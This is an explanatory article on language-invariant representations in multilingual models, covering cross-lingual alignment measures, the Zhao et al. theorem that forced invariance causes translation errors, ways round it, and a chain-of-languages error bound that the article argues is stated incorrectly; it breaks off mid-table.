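# Language-invariant representations: what theory and evidence say about generalisation across languages

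## What does it mean for languages to share a representation?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that handles text in many languages. The network turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called its representation, and researchers have long suspected that "The dog sleeps" and "El perro duerme" get nearly the same list. If so, a skill learned on English text should work on Spanish text without further training, and a translation system should need examples for only some pairs of languages. A language-invariant representation is the extreme case, in which the numbers have the same overall distribution whichever language the text comes from, so the language cannot be identified from them.

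Theorists have proved results about what language-invariant representations can and cannot do, and experimenters have measured how close real models come to having them. The two groups often mean different things by "shared" and by generalising "across languages".

### From text to numbers and back

An encoder is the part of a network that turns text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector based on the tokens around it. The output of any layer is a representation. Averaging over the tokens gives one vector for the whole sentence, which can be pictured as a point in space. A decoder produces text from a representation. In a translation system, the encoder takes in text in the source language,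 the one translated from, and the decoder produces text in the target language.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, engineers run the network over large amounts of raw text and adjust it until it predicts missing or upcoming tokens well. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller set of labelled examples of one task, such as marking the names of people and places. They often add only a thin layer on top, which converts the network's final vectors into answers. Any simple rule that converts vectors into answers is called a readout.

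### From rotated word vectors to mixed text

The idea predates these models. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained English and Spanish word vectors separately and found that the words for one to five formed nearly the same pattern in both languages, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. They fitted a linear map on 5,000 word pairs and tested it on the next 1,000 words. With vectors trained on several billion words of news text, the right Spanish word ranked first 53% of the time and in the top five 75% of the time. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, learned a map without a dictionary. They trained a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish mapped vectors of one language from real vectors of the other, and trained the map to make the two hard to distinguish.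 They kept the map close to a pure rotation or reflection, which preserves every distance within a language, and then refined it using frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours. On an English–Italian test this method reached 66.2%, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

Translation engineers, meanwhile, built the sharing into a single network. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, used one encoder and one decoder for all their languages, adding only a token at the start of the input to name the target language. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, trained an encoder and decoder for 93 languages on 223 million sentences of parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, and then kept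 only the encoder. Google pretrained Multilingual BERT without parallel text, on Wikipedia in 104 languages with no language labels. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that tasks it learned in one language worked surprisingly well in others. Large language models have since been trained the same way on far more text. Describing them as trained "without parallel data" is only loosely accurate, because natural multilingual text contains shared words, stray translations and passages that switch language midway, as Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) point out in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*.

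### Three properties under one name

Most papers call what these systems achieve "alignment", a term that the survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) describes as overloaded. Some authors use it to mean that translations lie closer together than unrelated sentences do; others mean that a readout trained on one language works on another. These two properties should be kept distinct from each other and from language-invariance, a third property that the theory adds.

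**Language-invariant** describes whole distributions, and the usual measure is total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions P and Q over a list of possible vectors z,

d(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.

Suppose an encoder can output only three vectors. It maps English sentences to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Spanish sentences with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability of the first vector differs by 0.2 between the languages, and no event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.2. Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2, gives the same result. If a fair coin toss picks the language and an observer sees only the vector, their best guess at the language is right with probability (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60%. This probability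 rises from 50% at distance 0 to 100% at distance 1. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, call an encoder ε-universal when the distance between the output distributions of every two languages is at most ε. That ε is the invariance gap, and exact invariance means ε = 0.

We call two languages **aligned** when they encode the same information along the same directions, so that a readout fitted on one works on the other without refitting. This is the sense used in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Two languages are **geometrically similar** when sentences have matching neighbours or distances in both, even if the coordinates differ. Geometric similarity can be compared even between two models trained separately.

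A toy case separates them. Language A has four equally common sentences, and the encoder puts them at the corners of a rectangle, with the animal on the horizontal axis and the action on the vertical. Two readouts fit language A perfectly: "cat" if the horizontal coordinate is positive, and "eats" if the vertical one is. Language B has the same four sentences in translation, also equally common. One possible layout for B is a mirror image:

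```
       Language A                      Language B, mirrored

  dog eats   |   cat eats          cat eats   |   dog eats
  -----------+-----------          -----------+-----------
  dog sleeps |   cat sleeps        cat sleeps |   dog sleeps
```

The table gives the coordinates for this layout and three others.

| Layout | Dog sleeps | Dog eats | Cat sleeps | Cat eats | Invariant? | Aligned? | Similar? |
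|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for comparison | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | | | |
| B mirrored | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| B scrambled | (−2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | yes | no | no |
| B shifted | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | no | yes | yes |
| B stretched | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 3) | no | yes | no |

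In the mirrored layout, B occupies the same four points as A, so the total variation distance is 0, and the distances between B's sentences match those between A's. But the animal readout is wrong on every sentence. The action readout still works, so alignment can hold for one piece of information and fail for another. Scrambling keeps the same four points but changes which sentences are neighbours, so the sentence nearest to "dog sleeps" is now "cat eats". The shifted layout moves every point half a unit right and half a unit up. Both readouts still get every sentence right and the shape is intact, but A and B no longer share any points, so the total variation distance is 1, and it would be 1 even for a much smaller shift. Stretching also leaves both readouts correct, but the nearest neighbour of "dog sleeps" changes from "dog eats" to "cat sleeps".

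Even when translations overlap perfectly, the representation may not be invariant. Suppose B's sentences are encoded exactly where their translations in A are, but B's speakers write about cats three times as often as about dogs. The distance is then ¼ because of what the speakers write about, not because of the encoder. Zhao and colleagues use such differences in subject matter to prove that forcing invariance can cause translation errors.

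A common test of language-neutrality is to train a classifier to identify the language from the vector, and the representation passes if the classifier fails. Hämmerl and colleagues describe this as a stricter goal than even the strong form of alignment, but logically it is a different goal. The mirrored layout defeats every such classifier even though it puts "cat" where "dog" should be.

Real models most resemble the shifted layout. Pires and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, calculated the average displacement from English to German in multilingual BERT, and added it to each English vector. The nearest German vector was then the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared 88 languages in XLM-R, a similar model. After they subtracted each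 language's mean, the remaining differences in layers six to eleven were on average no greater than a five-degree rotation would produce, so the languages differed mainly in their means. Shifting one language's vectors by the difference in means and projecting them onto another language's main directions raised the share of predicted tokens belonging to that other language from 10% to 47%.

The gap between languages persists in newer models. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) uses 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and finds three clear clusters, one per language. Subject matter cannot explain the clusters, because the sentences are translations of one another. Overlapping directions alone are also not enough to infer alignment. Riemenschneider and Frank studied a small model whose two languages had no tokens in common and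 found that it used the same few directions for both, but its representations of matching numbers were far apart.

Evidence is mixed on whether closeness between translations predicts how well skills carry over between languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), which tests models on tasks demonstrated in the prompt, reports that closeness in the last layer correlates with transfer much more strongly than linguistic similarity does, though the size of the difference depends on the task and the model. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) finds that for encoder models, closeness scores are an unreliable guide to whether more alignment will help or hurt transfer. The toy case suggests one reason these scores can mislead. A popular "strong" score counts how often a sentence lies nearer to its translation than to any other sentence in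 its own language. In the stretched layout, each translation is 2.2 units away and the nearest sentence in the same language is 2 units away, so the score by straight-line distance is zero even though both readouts transfer perfectly.

### Three tests of generalisation

"It works across languages" can describe the outcome of three quite different experiments.

The first concerns an unseen pair, meaning two languages that were both in training but never paired with each other. Johnson and colleagues trained a system on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish text, then had it translate Portuguese into Spanish. On a translation graph, where the points are languages and the edges are the pairs with parallel text, Portuguese and Spanish have no edge between them. They called this zero-shot translation, which is easy to confuse with the transfer of tasks described below.

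An unseen language is a harder case because training included no text in it. Artetxe and Schwenk built a test set of 112 languages, including several that their encoder had not been trained on, though it had been trained on related languages. The line between seen and unseen is less sharp than the definition suggests, because some seen languages have very little training text. Their training set had only 732 sentences for Irish, and the encoder failed to match Irish and English translations about 95% of the time. For German, with 8.7 million sentences, the figure was about 1%. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) notes that transfer can succeed for languages outside pretraining "with few adjustments", but if an adjustment uses text in the new language, that language is no longer unseen.

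Zero-shot transfer, finally, means fine-tuning a model for a task in one language (the "source") and testing it on the same task in another (the "target"), where both languages were in the pretraining data. When Pires and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT to label parts of speech using only Urdu, it scored 91% on Hindi, which has a different script, but after fine-tuning in English it scored only 49% on Japanese.

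Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others. A theorem about an unseen pair can rely on both languages having appeared in training, which is not possible for an unseen language. Transfer between pretrained languages doesn't show that a model can handle an unseen one either. Pires and colleagues trained the part-of-speech labeller on ordinary Hindi and English and tested it on text mixing the two. It scored 87% with the Hindi in its usual script, but 50% on the same text with the Hindi spelled in Latin letters, a form of the language that was not in the pretraining text.

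A good transfer score is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it looks. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, object to equating the two, because fine-tuning changes the model and because overlapping words or the usual position of the answer can inflate the score. A task may also need only one piece of information to line up across languages, whereas translation needs nearly all of it. With the mirrored layout, a test on "sleeps" and "eats" would show perfect transfer from A to B, but a decoder trained only on A's vectors would still decode every mention of a dog in B as a cat.

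## Why can making languages indistinguishable force translation errors?

Suppose a system translates Spanish and Portuguese into English, and its Spanish–English training text is mostly news while its Portuguese–English text is mostly scripture. A sentence's topic is then a clue to its language. If engineers train the encoder until nobody can identify the source language from its vectors, the vectors must also lose some of the difference between news and scripture. The decoder works only from the vectors, so some translations will be wrong. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues proved that no system of this kind can avoid such errors, however much data and computing power it has.

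### The theorem for two source languages

The setting is deliberately favourable, since every Spanish or Portuguese sentence has exactly one correct English translation and the training text contains no mistakes. Any output that differs from the correct translation, even by one word, counts as an error. Err(Spanish) is the probability of an error on a random sentence from the Spanish corpus, and Err(Portuguese) is defined the same way for the Portuguese corpus.

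Let T₁ be the distribution of correct English translations in the Spanish corpus, and T₂ the distribution in the Portuguese corpus. If the encoder's invariance gap is ε, then for every decoder

Err(Spanish) + Err(Portuguese) ≥ d(T₁, T₂) − ε.

The proof compares the correct translations with the system's actual outputs, which have distribution O₁ for Spanish and O₂ for Portuguese.

By the data-processing inequality, decoding cannot increase the distance between the two languages' distributions. For any set of English sentences, the decoder outputs a sentence from the set exactly when the vector lies in the region that it decodes into that set. The probability of landing in that region differs between the languages by at most ε, so the probability of outputting a sentence from the set also differs by at most ε. Hence d(O₁, O₂) ≤ ε.

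A lemma then bounds distance by error. If a perfect translator and the system are given the same random Spanish sentence, their outputs differ only when the system makes an error, so the probability of any event can differ between T₁ and O₁ by at most the error rate. Therefore d(T₁, O₁) ≤ Err(Spanish), and likewise d(T₂, O₂) ≤ Err(Portuguese).

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality: going from T₁ to T₂ directly is never longer than going through O₁ and O₂. So

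d(T₁, T₂) ≤ d(T₁, O₁) + d(O₁, O₂) + d(O₂, T₂) ≤ Err(Spanish) + ε + Err(Portuguese),

and moving ε to the other side gives the theorem. In short, if the correct outputs are far apart and the actual outputs are close together, the actual outputs must be wrong for at least one language.

### News and scripture

Suppose the Spanish corpus is 80% news and 20% scripture, and the Portuguese corpus is the reverse. The corpora differ in no other way, and no sentence is both news and scripture. The probability that a sentence is news differs by 0.6 between the corpora, and no other event's probability differs by more, so d(T₁, T₂) = 0.6. With ε = 0, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.6, so at least one is 0.3 or higher.

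Four encoders illustrate how these translation errors arise. Whenever one of them gives a sentence a vector that belongs to the other genre, the decoder translates that sentence as something else.

| What the encoder does | Distance between languages | Spanish errors | Portuguese errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes sentences with the same meaning identically | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encodes half of the Portuguese scripture as news | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
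| Encodes three quarters of the Portuguese scripture as news | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Encodes three eighths of the Spanish news as scripture and three eighths of the Portuguese scripture as news | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In every row the errors sum to exactly 0.6 minus the distance, so no tighter bound holds in general. The last two rows also show that the theorem does not determine how the error is divided between the two languages. Portuguese may have all of it, or both may have some.

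Nobody knows d(T₁, T₂) for real corpora, but a classifier trained to tell which corpus an English sentence came from can give a lower bound. If it is right 80% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of sentences from each corpus, the distance is at least 0.6, by the same formula that links distance to guessing the language from a vector. Zhao and colleagues expect large distances to be common in practice, because language pairs with plenty of parallel text tend to cover many subjects, while the text for a scarce pair may come from a single domain such as sports or product reviews.

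### From two source languages to many

The definition needs a small change for a system with K languages on both sides. The input starts with a token naming the target language, and the vector has to preserve that information so that the decoder can produce the right language. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the space of vectors into one region per target language. They require invariance only within each region, so for a given target, the vectors from any two source languages must be at most ε apart.

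Write d(i, j; k) for the distance between the correct translations into language k in the corpus from language i and in the corpus from language j. The worst error rate among all the translation directions then satisfies

worst error ≥ ½ · (largest d(i, j; k)) − ε/2.

This follows from applying the two-language theorem to the most mismatched pair of sources, since the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. For the average over all K² directions, which include "translating" each language into itself, the bound is

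average error ≥ [1 / (K²(K − 1))] · Σₖ Σ_{i<j} d(i, j; k) − ε/2.

This follows from applying the theorem to every pair of sources for a given target and adding up the results. Each source appears in K − 1 pairs, which gives the factor K − 1. The right-hand side is half the average distance minus ε/2.

The lower bound on the worst error can be much higher than the lower bound on the average. Suppose there are ten languages and that, for every target, nine of the source corpora are 80% news while the tenth is 80% scripture. With ε = 0, the worst error must be at least 0.3, but the average need only be 0.06. A system reaches that average if it translates the nine languages perfectly and gets 60% of the tenth wrong. Developers who track only the average could easily miss how badly it translates the tenth language.

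Using a separate encoder for each language doesn't help. The proof never asks how the vectors came to have similar distributions.

### Sharing meaning costs nothing

The first encoder in the table makes no errors. It aligns the two languages perfectly, but it is not language-invariant, because the corpora differ in subject matter, as in the earlier example of speakers who write more often about cats. The errors in the other three rows come from forcing the distributions to match even though the content differs. So summaries that present the theorem as an argument against a shared representation of meaning are wrong.

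Experiments on translation without parallel text fit this reading. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the method of Conneau and colleagues, which uses a discriminator to match the word vectors of two languages. They used English and Spanish text from parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, cutting every corpus to 1.1 million sentences. The method worked well when the text in both languages came from the same domain, finding the right translation 47% of the time on Wikipedia, but its accuracy was close to zero when the domains differed. Replacing the discriminator with a crude dictionary of words spelled identically in both languages gave decent results in many of the mismatched cases, because these words served as known translations that determined the map between the languages.

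Whole translation systems fail in a similar way. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, trained systems on unpaired text, with United Nations documents in one language and either more United Nations documents or general web pages in the other. Translation quality deteriorated rapidly when the two languages' texts came from different domains. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, also found that mismatched domains severely harm translation. In all their experiments, systems given 50,000 translated sentence pairs beat the best system trained without any.

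None of these experiments directly tests the theorem. The word-vector methods allow little more than a rotation, so they never reach ε = 0, and their collapse is much worse than the theorem requires. A change of domain also changes which words are neighbours, which harms any method that relies on matching shapes. The experiments do support the practical lesson that matching whole distributions is fragile when content differs, and that a modest number of known translations is a good remedy.

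There is also evidence that it helps when translations have similar representations. *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens* (2023) compares the vectors that pass from encoder to decoder at each step of producing a translation. Languages with more similar vectors tended to gain more from joint training, relative to systems trained on a single language pair. This is a correlation, which could arise because related languages both have more similar vectors and help each other more. The paper calls identical vectors "language invariant", but it measures agreement between translations, and the theorem does not imply that such agreement forces errors.

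### Where the argument came from

The theorem adapts an argument about domain adaptation, where engineers have labelled examples from one domain (say, photographs of handwritten digits) but only unlabelled examples from a second (photographs of house numbers). A popular approach trains an encoder so that a discriminator cannot tell the domains apart, while a classifier learns the labels in the first domain. The justification was an upper bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Error in the second domain is at most the sum of the error in the first, a distance between the domains, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Engineers worked on reducing the first two terms and hoped that the third would stay small.

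*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an invariant representation forces errors even though a single rule labels both domains correctly. The old domain consists of numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 for those above −½. The new domain is spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 for those below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right for both. An encoder that adds 1 to the old numbers and subtracts 1 from the new ones spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so the representation is perfectly invariant. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the old domain and the lower half in the new one. Any answer a classifier gives at any point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always sum to 1.

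This is the mirrored layout of cats and dogs in one dimension. Both domains have equal shares of each label, so the lower bound is zero, but a lower bound of zero does not guarantee low error. A guarantee needs an upper bound, and the one in the same paper has a different last term, the disagreement between the two domains' correct labelling rules. In translation, invariance would help only if the same vector also meant the same thing in both languages.

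When the label shares do differ, the 2019 paper proves that

error(old) + error(new) ≥ ½ · (D(labels) − D(vectors))²,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The proof has the same skeleton: data processing, a lemma tying distance to error, and the triangle inequality. The bound is weaker, though. If the task is to label sentences as news or scripture, it gives a combined error of at least 0.14 for the two corpora above, where total variation distance gives 0.6.

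The stronger form appeared the same year in a paper on fairness, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019). If predictions must be statistically independent of a person's group, the error rates for two groups must sum to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of positive cases. Zhao and Gordon named multilingual translation as another possible use of the proof. The translation theorem replaces groups with languages and yes-or-no labels with whole sentences, and it allows for a gap ε.

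In the 2019 domain-adaptation paper, Zhao and colleagues also trained a discriminator-based system on four pairings of three datasets of digit images, in which the digits occur in different proportions. Accuracy in the new domain rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy in the old domain kept improving. They attribute the decline to too much matching, as the theory predicts, although the curves alone don't rule out other effects of long training.

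### How much accuracy does partial invariance save?

The trade-off in the translation theorem is linear, so each 0.1 increase in ε allows the combined error to be 0.1 lower. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) describe the trade-off in terms of information. They plot every possible encoder as a point. One axis shows how many bits its vectors carry about the answer, and the other shows how many they carry about the attribute to be hidden. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a biased one carries less.

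For a yes-or-no answer Y and a two-valued attribute A, they find both ends of the frontier. An encoder that hides A completely can keep at most

H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

bits about Y. Here H is the number of bits needed to settle a quantity, and Δ is the difference in the rate of "yes" between the two groups. At the other end, an encoder that keeps everything about Y must reveal as much about A as Y itself does.

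If Y is the genre and A is the source language, with equal amounts of Spanish and Portuguese, then each holds one bit and Δ is 0.6. A completely invariant encoder therefore keeps at most 0.4 bits about the genre, while one that preserves the genre completely reveals 0.28 bits about the language. An encoder can reach any point on the straight line between these two results by choosing at random between the two methods. Some encoders may do better than the line, since for classification the paper proves only what is achievable between the two ends. For predicting a continuous quantity, it derives the whole curve, which is exact when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Full invariance then removes a share ρ² of the variance that could have been predicted, where ρ is the correlation between the quantity and the hidden attribute.

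If Portuguese makes up only 1% of the text, the factor H(A) falls from 1 bit to 0.08, and the minimum average loss drops to about 0.05 bits. The minimum is this low because nearly all of the loss can be concentrated on Portuguese, where getting 60% of sentences wrong adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. Any training method that minimises average loss while enforcing invariance therefore favours this outcome.

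### Ways round the theorem

One repair is to require invariance only among examples with the same correct answer. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition generalised label shift. News vectors must have the same distribution in Spanish and Portuguese, and so must scripture vectors, but the proportions of the two genres may differ. A perfect labeller always meets this condition, but violates ordinary invariance whenever the proportions differ. If the condition holds, the two domains' error rates sum to at most twice the old domain's error rate on its worst class. An encoder that gives every input the same vector also meets the condition, but its worst-class error is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

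The condition is hard to enforce because engineers have no labels in the new domain, so in practice they reweight the data. If each Spanish news sentence counts a quarter as much (0.2/0.8) and each scripture sentence four times as much (0.8/0.2), the Spanish corpus has the same mix as the Portuguese one. Matching the reweighted distributions no longer forces any errors.

The weights can come from a flawed classifier, provided that the condition holds and that the classifier's pattern of errors can be inverted. Suppose a classifier trained on the Spanish corpus labels 90% of each genre correctly. If 20% of the Portuguese corpus is news, the classifier will label 26% of it as news (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). Since its error rates are known from Spanish, we can work back from 26% to the true share, and hence to the weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added this step to three existing methods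 and saw large gains where the label proportions differed most.

Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, explain in general terms why weights help. Without weights, a representation can have the same distribution in both domains and the same link between vectors and labels only if the labels are equally common in both. With suitable weights, only the link has to be the same. When they sharply changed the label proportions in the digit and office-object tests, methods based on plain invariance got considerably worse, while theirs held up.

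Reweighting cannot add a kind of text that a corpus lacks, such as scripture. In translation, the "classes" are also whole sentences, most of which never occur twice, so engineers could balance genres or topics but not individual sentences.

Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest another repair, which is to let the decoder use the input as well as the invariant vector. The data-processing step assumes that the decoder gets all its information from the vector. If it can also use the original words, its outputs for the two languages may differ by more than ε, and the proof fails. Even a little extra information, such as which language the input is in, can be enough to prevent errors. Suppose an encoder correctly labels 20% of each corpus "news" and 20% "scripture", and marks the remaining 60% "unclear". In Spanish the unclear sentences are all news, and in Portuguese they are all scripture.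 The labels have the same distribution in both languages, but a decoder that is also given the language can recover every genre.

Finally, one can assume that every corpus expresses content from one common distribution. Then d(T₁, T₂) is zero, and so is the bound. The positive results on how few language pairs suffice rely on this assumption.

### Do present language models pay this cost?

Large language models do not meet the theorem's main condition, because nobody trains them to make languages indistinguishable. They are trained to predict the next token, and information about the language helps greatly with that. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* reports that a classifier can distinguish more than 200 languages with high accuracy at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. If a classifier can nearly always separate two languages, ε for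 that pair is close to 1. Since d(T₁, T₂) cannot exceed 1, the lower bound is then close to zero or negative, so the theorem does not require any substantial translation error.

The language signal is hard to remove even on purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimates the directions in which a model's vectors differ by language and deletes them, one layer at a time. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors can still identify the language, even though a classifier trained before the deletion usually does much worse afterwards. Claims that a model has become "language-neutral" should therefore rest on a freshly trained classifier, since only that gives a lower bound on the remaining ε. The same work finds that when such deletions seem to improve a model's reasoning, the model has usually stopped answering in the requested language. Zhao and colleagues anticipated this problem when they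 reserved a region of vectors for each target language.

Reweighting, one of the repairs, does not describe how these models work, since their training includes no step that matches distributions. Generalised label shift fits only loosely, because strictly it would require translations to have the same vectors in every language, and they don't. It may hold for part of the representation. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that a fact depends on a component of the model's weights that all the languages share, plus a smaller component for each language. Deleting the shared component erases the fact in every language, while deleting one language's own component does selective damage. The theorem would apply to the shared component if the model answered from it alone, but the model also uses the language-specific components.

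Current language models most closely match the case where the decoder can use the input. They don't have to pass everything through a single sentence vector. When a model produces the first word of its answer, information from the prompt passes through the layers in order, so the data-processing step would apply to all the token vectors of one layer taken together. From the second word on, the model also uses the prompt's token vectors at every layer, including the lowest, where the original wording is almost intact.

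The theorem still matters to anyone who penalises representations for revealing the language of a text, whether to improve transfer or to merge a scarce language with a common one. If the texts in the two languages differ in content, the penalty conflicts with accuracy, and the scarce language is likely to lose accuracy. Applying the penalty only to sentences and their translations avoids the conflict, because their content is the same.

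## How many language pairs must a translator be trained on?

By 2016 Google supported more than 100 languages. Johnson and colleagues noted that translating between all of them with a separate model for each source and target would in theory take 10,000 models. Even translating only to and from English would take more than 200. The shortage of parallel text is a tighter limit than the number of models, because most of the 4,950 pairs among 100 languages have little or none.

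Zhao and colleagues followed their impossibility theorem with a positive one, in which training on 99 well-chosen pairs is enough for all 4,950. It assumes that every language expresses content from one common source, and that the trained pairs link all the languages, directly or through intermediate languages. The count of 99 is correct, but the paper's error bound is wrong because it understates how fast errors can build up along a chain of languages.

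### One stock of meanings

In the model behind the theorem, text comes about in two steps. Chance picks a meaning z, a point in a space of meanings, from a distribution that is the same for all languages. Each language then has its own decoder, which turns z into a sentence, and its own encoder, which recovers z from the sentence exactly. A Portuguese sentence and its Spanish translation are two renderings of the same z, so the correct translator encodes with the Portuguese encoder and decodes with the Spanish decoder:

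T(Portuguese → Spanish) = E(Spanish)⁻¹ ∘ E(Portuguese).

Here E⁻¹ is the decoder, the inverse of the encoder, and ∘ means that the map on the right acts first.

Every corpus now draws on the same distribution of meanings, so d(T₁, T₂) = 0 and the impossibility theorem's lower bound disappears. The true encoders are perfectly language-invariant. They are also aligned, because a given vector means the same thing in every language.

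The learner does not know the true encoders. It chooses one encoder per language from a fixed class F, aiming for a small error on every pair that has parallel text. The positive theorem treats sentences as vectors and defines the error for a pair as the average squared distance between the translator's output and the correct translation. In the impossibility theorem, by contrast, any output that was not exactly right counted as an error.

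A toy example shows how a system can learn to translate between two languages without seeing them paired. Suppose every meaning is a point on a circle. English sentences are the points themselves, Portuguese sentences are the points turned by 30°, and Spanish sentences are the points turned by 70°. The system can learn the 30° turn from Portuguese–English text and the 70° turn from English–Spanish text. To translate Portuguese into Spanish, it must therefore turn a sentence by the difference, 40°.

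The theorem guarantees good translations, but not that the learner recovers the true space of meanings. If the learner rotates all its encoders by an extra 15°, every translation stays the same, so the parallel text does not determine the true space.

The same freedom explains why the translation graph must be connected. If we add Czech and Slovak with parallel text only between the two of them, the learner can turn both their encoders by any angle without changing its error on any trained pair. Its translations from Czech into Spanish could therefore be off by any amount. Connecting K languages takes at least K − 1 pairs, and in this model that many are enough. Translating to or from a language outside the graph requires different assumptions.

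### From trained pairs to unseen ones

The first part of the proof shows that a small error on the training sentences of a language pair implies a small error on new sentences of the same pair. The second part extends that guarantee along a path through the graph.

For one fixed choice of encoders, the average error over n sentences typically differs from the true average by something of order 1/√n. Estimating it to within η therefore takes about 1/η² sentences. But the learner picks its encoders after seeing the data, so the estimate has to hold for every encoder in the class at once. Zhao and colleagues replace the infinite class by a finite list, chosen so that every encoder is very close to one on the list. Covering the whole list multiplies the required text only by the logarithm of its length. The corpus for each edge then needs to be of order

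(1/η²) · log C(F),

where C(F) measures how rich the class of encoders is. With that much text, a pair with training error η has, with high probability, an error of at most 2η on new sentences. Halving η takes about four times as much text.

On a path from Portuguese through English to Spanish, applying the two learned translations in sequence gives the same result as the learned translation directly from Portuguese to Spanish. This is because each decoder is the inverse of its encoder, so the English decoder and encoder cancel out.

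To bound the error, compare three versions of the Spanish output:

1. the learned map into English, then the learned map into Spanish;
2. the correct map into English, then the learned map into Spanish;
3. the correct map into English, then the correct map into Spanish.

Versions 2 and 3 differ only by the error on the English–Spanish pair. The English sentences that reach this step have the same distribution as those in the English–Spanish corpus, because all corpora share one distribution of meanings. Versions 1 and 2 differ by the error on the Portuguese–English pair after it has passed through the learned map into Spanish, which may magnify it. Suppose every encoder and decoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most ρ, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor of ρ. The map into Spanish consists of one encoder and one decoder, so it magnifies the error by at most ρ². By the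 triangle inequality, versions 1 and 3 differ by at most the sum of these two differences. The same argument extends to longer paths, one edge at a time.

For a path of m edges, each with training error η, the paper concludes that

error ≤ 2ρ²mη.

### Squared distances do not add up

Zhao and colleagues define the error in their theorem as a squared distance, but their proof adds plain distances as though they were errors. The triangle inequality holds for distances but not for their squares. For example, two steps that are each off by 0.1 can leave the result off by 0.2. The squared error of the result is then 0.04, which is twice the sum of the two steps' squared errors, 0.01 each.

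Keeping the square throughout gives a different answer. On each edge the root-mean-square distance is at most √(2η), and at most ρ²√(2η) after magnification. Over m edges the distances sum to at most ρ²m√(2η). Squaring gives

error ≤ 2ρ⁴m²η,

which grows with the square of the path length.

No proof can establish the original bound, because there is a counterexample. Ten languages form a chain, with meanings on the circle as before, and each learned translation between neighbours turns sentences about 5.7° too far. Every sentence lands 0.1 from its correct place, so the squared error on each trained pair is 0.01. Translating from one end of the chain to the other turns sentences about 52° too far, which gives a squared error of 0.76. Rotations preserve distances, so ρ = 1, and the paper's bound for nine edges is 2 × 9 × 0.01 = 0.18. The corrected bound is 1.62.

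The linear formula describes a more benign situation, in which each of the nine turns is equally likely to go too far or not far enough, independently of the others. Most of the error would then cancel, and the average squared error would be about 0.09. But the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee that the errors are independent.

Zhao and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in July 2020 and still gave a bound proportional to path length in a summary that November. That bound is correct if "error" means root-mean-square distance, which grows linearly along the path. The main conclusion also holds. K − 1 pairs still suffice when the graph is connected and each pair has enough text, but the error bound for long paths changes.

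### Stars and chains

Two graphs with the same number of edges can give very different guarantees. In a star, every language has parallel text with one central language, so any two languages are at most two edges apart. In a chain, each language has parallel text only with its neighbours. The table gives the bound for the two languages farthest apart, assuming η = 0.01 and ρ = 1.

| Languages | Graph | Trained pairs | Longest path | Paper's bound | Corrected bound |
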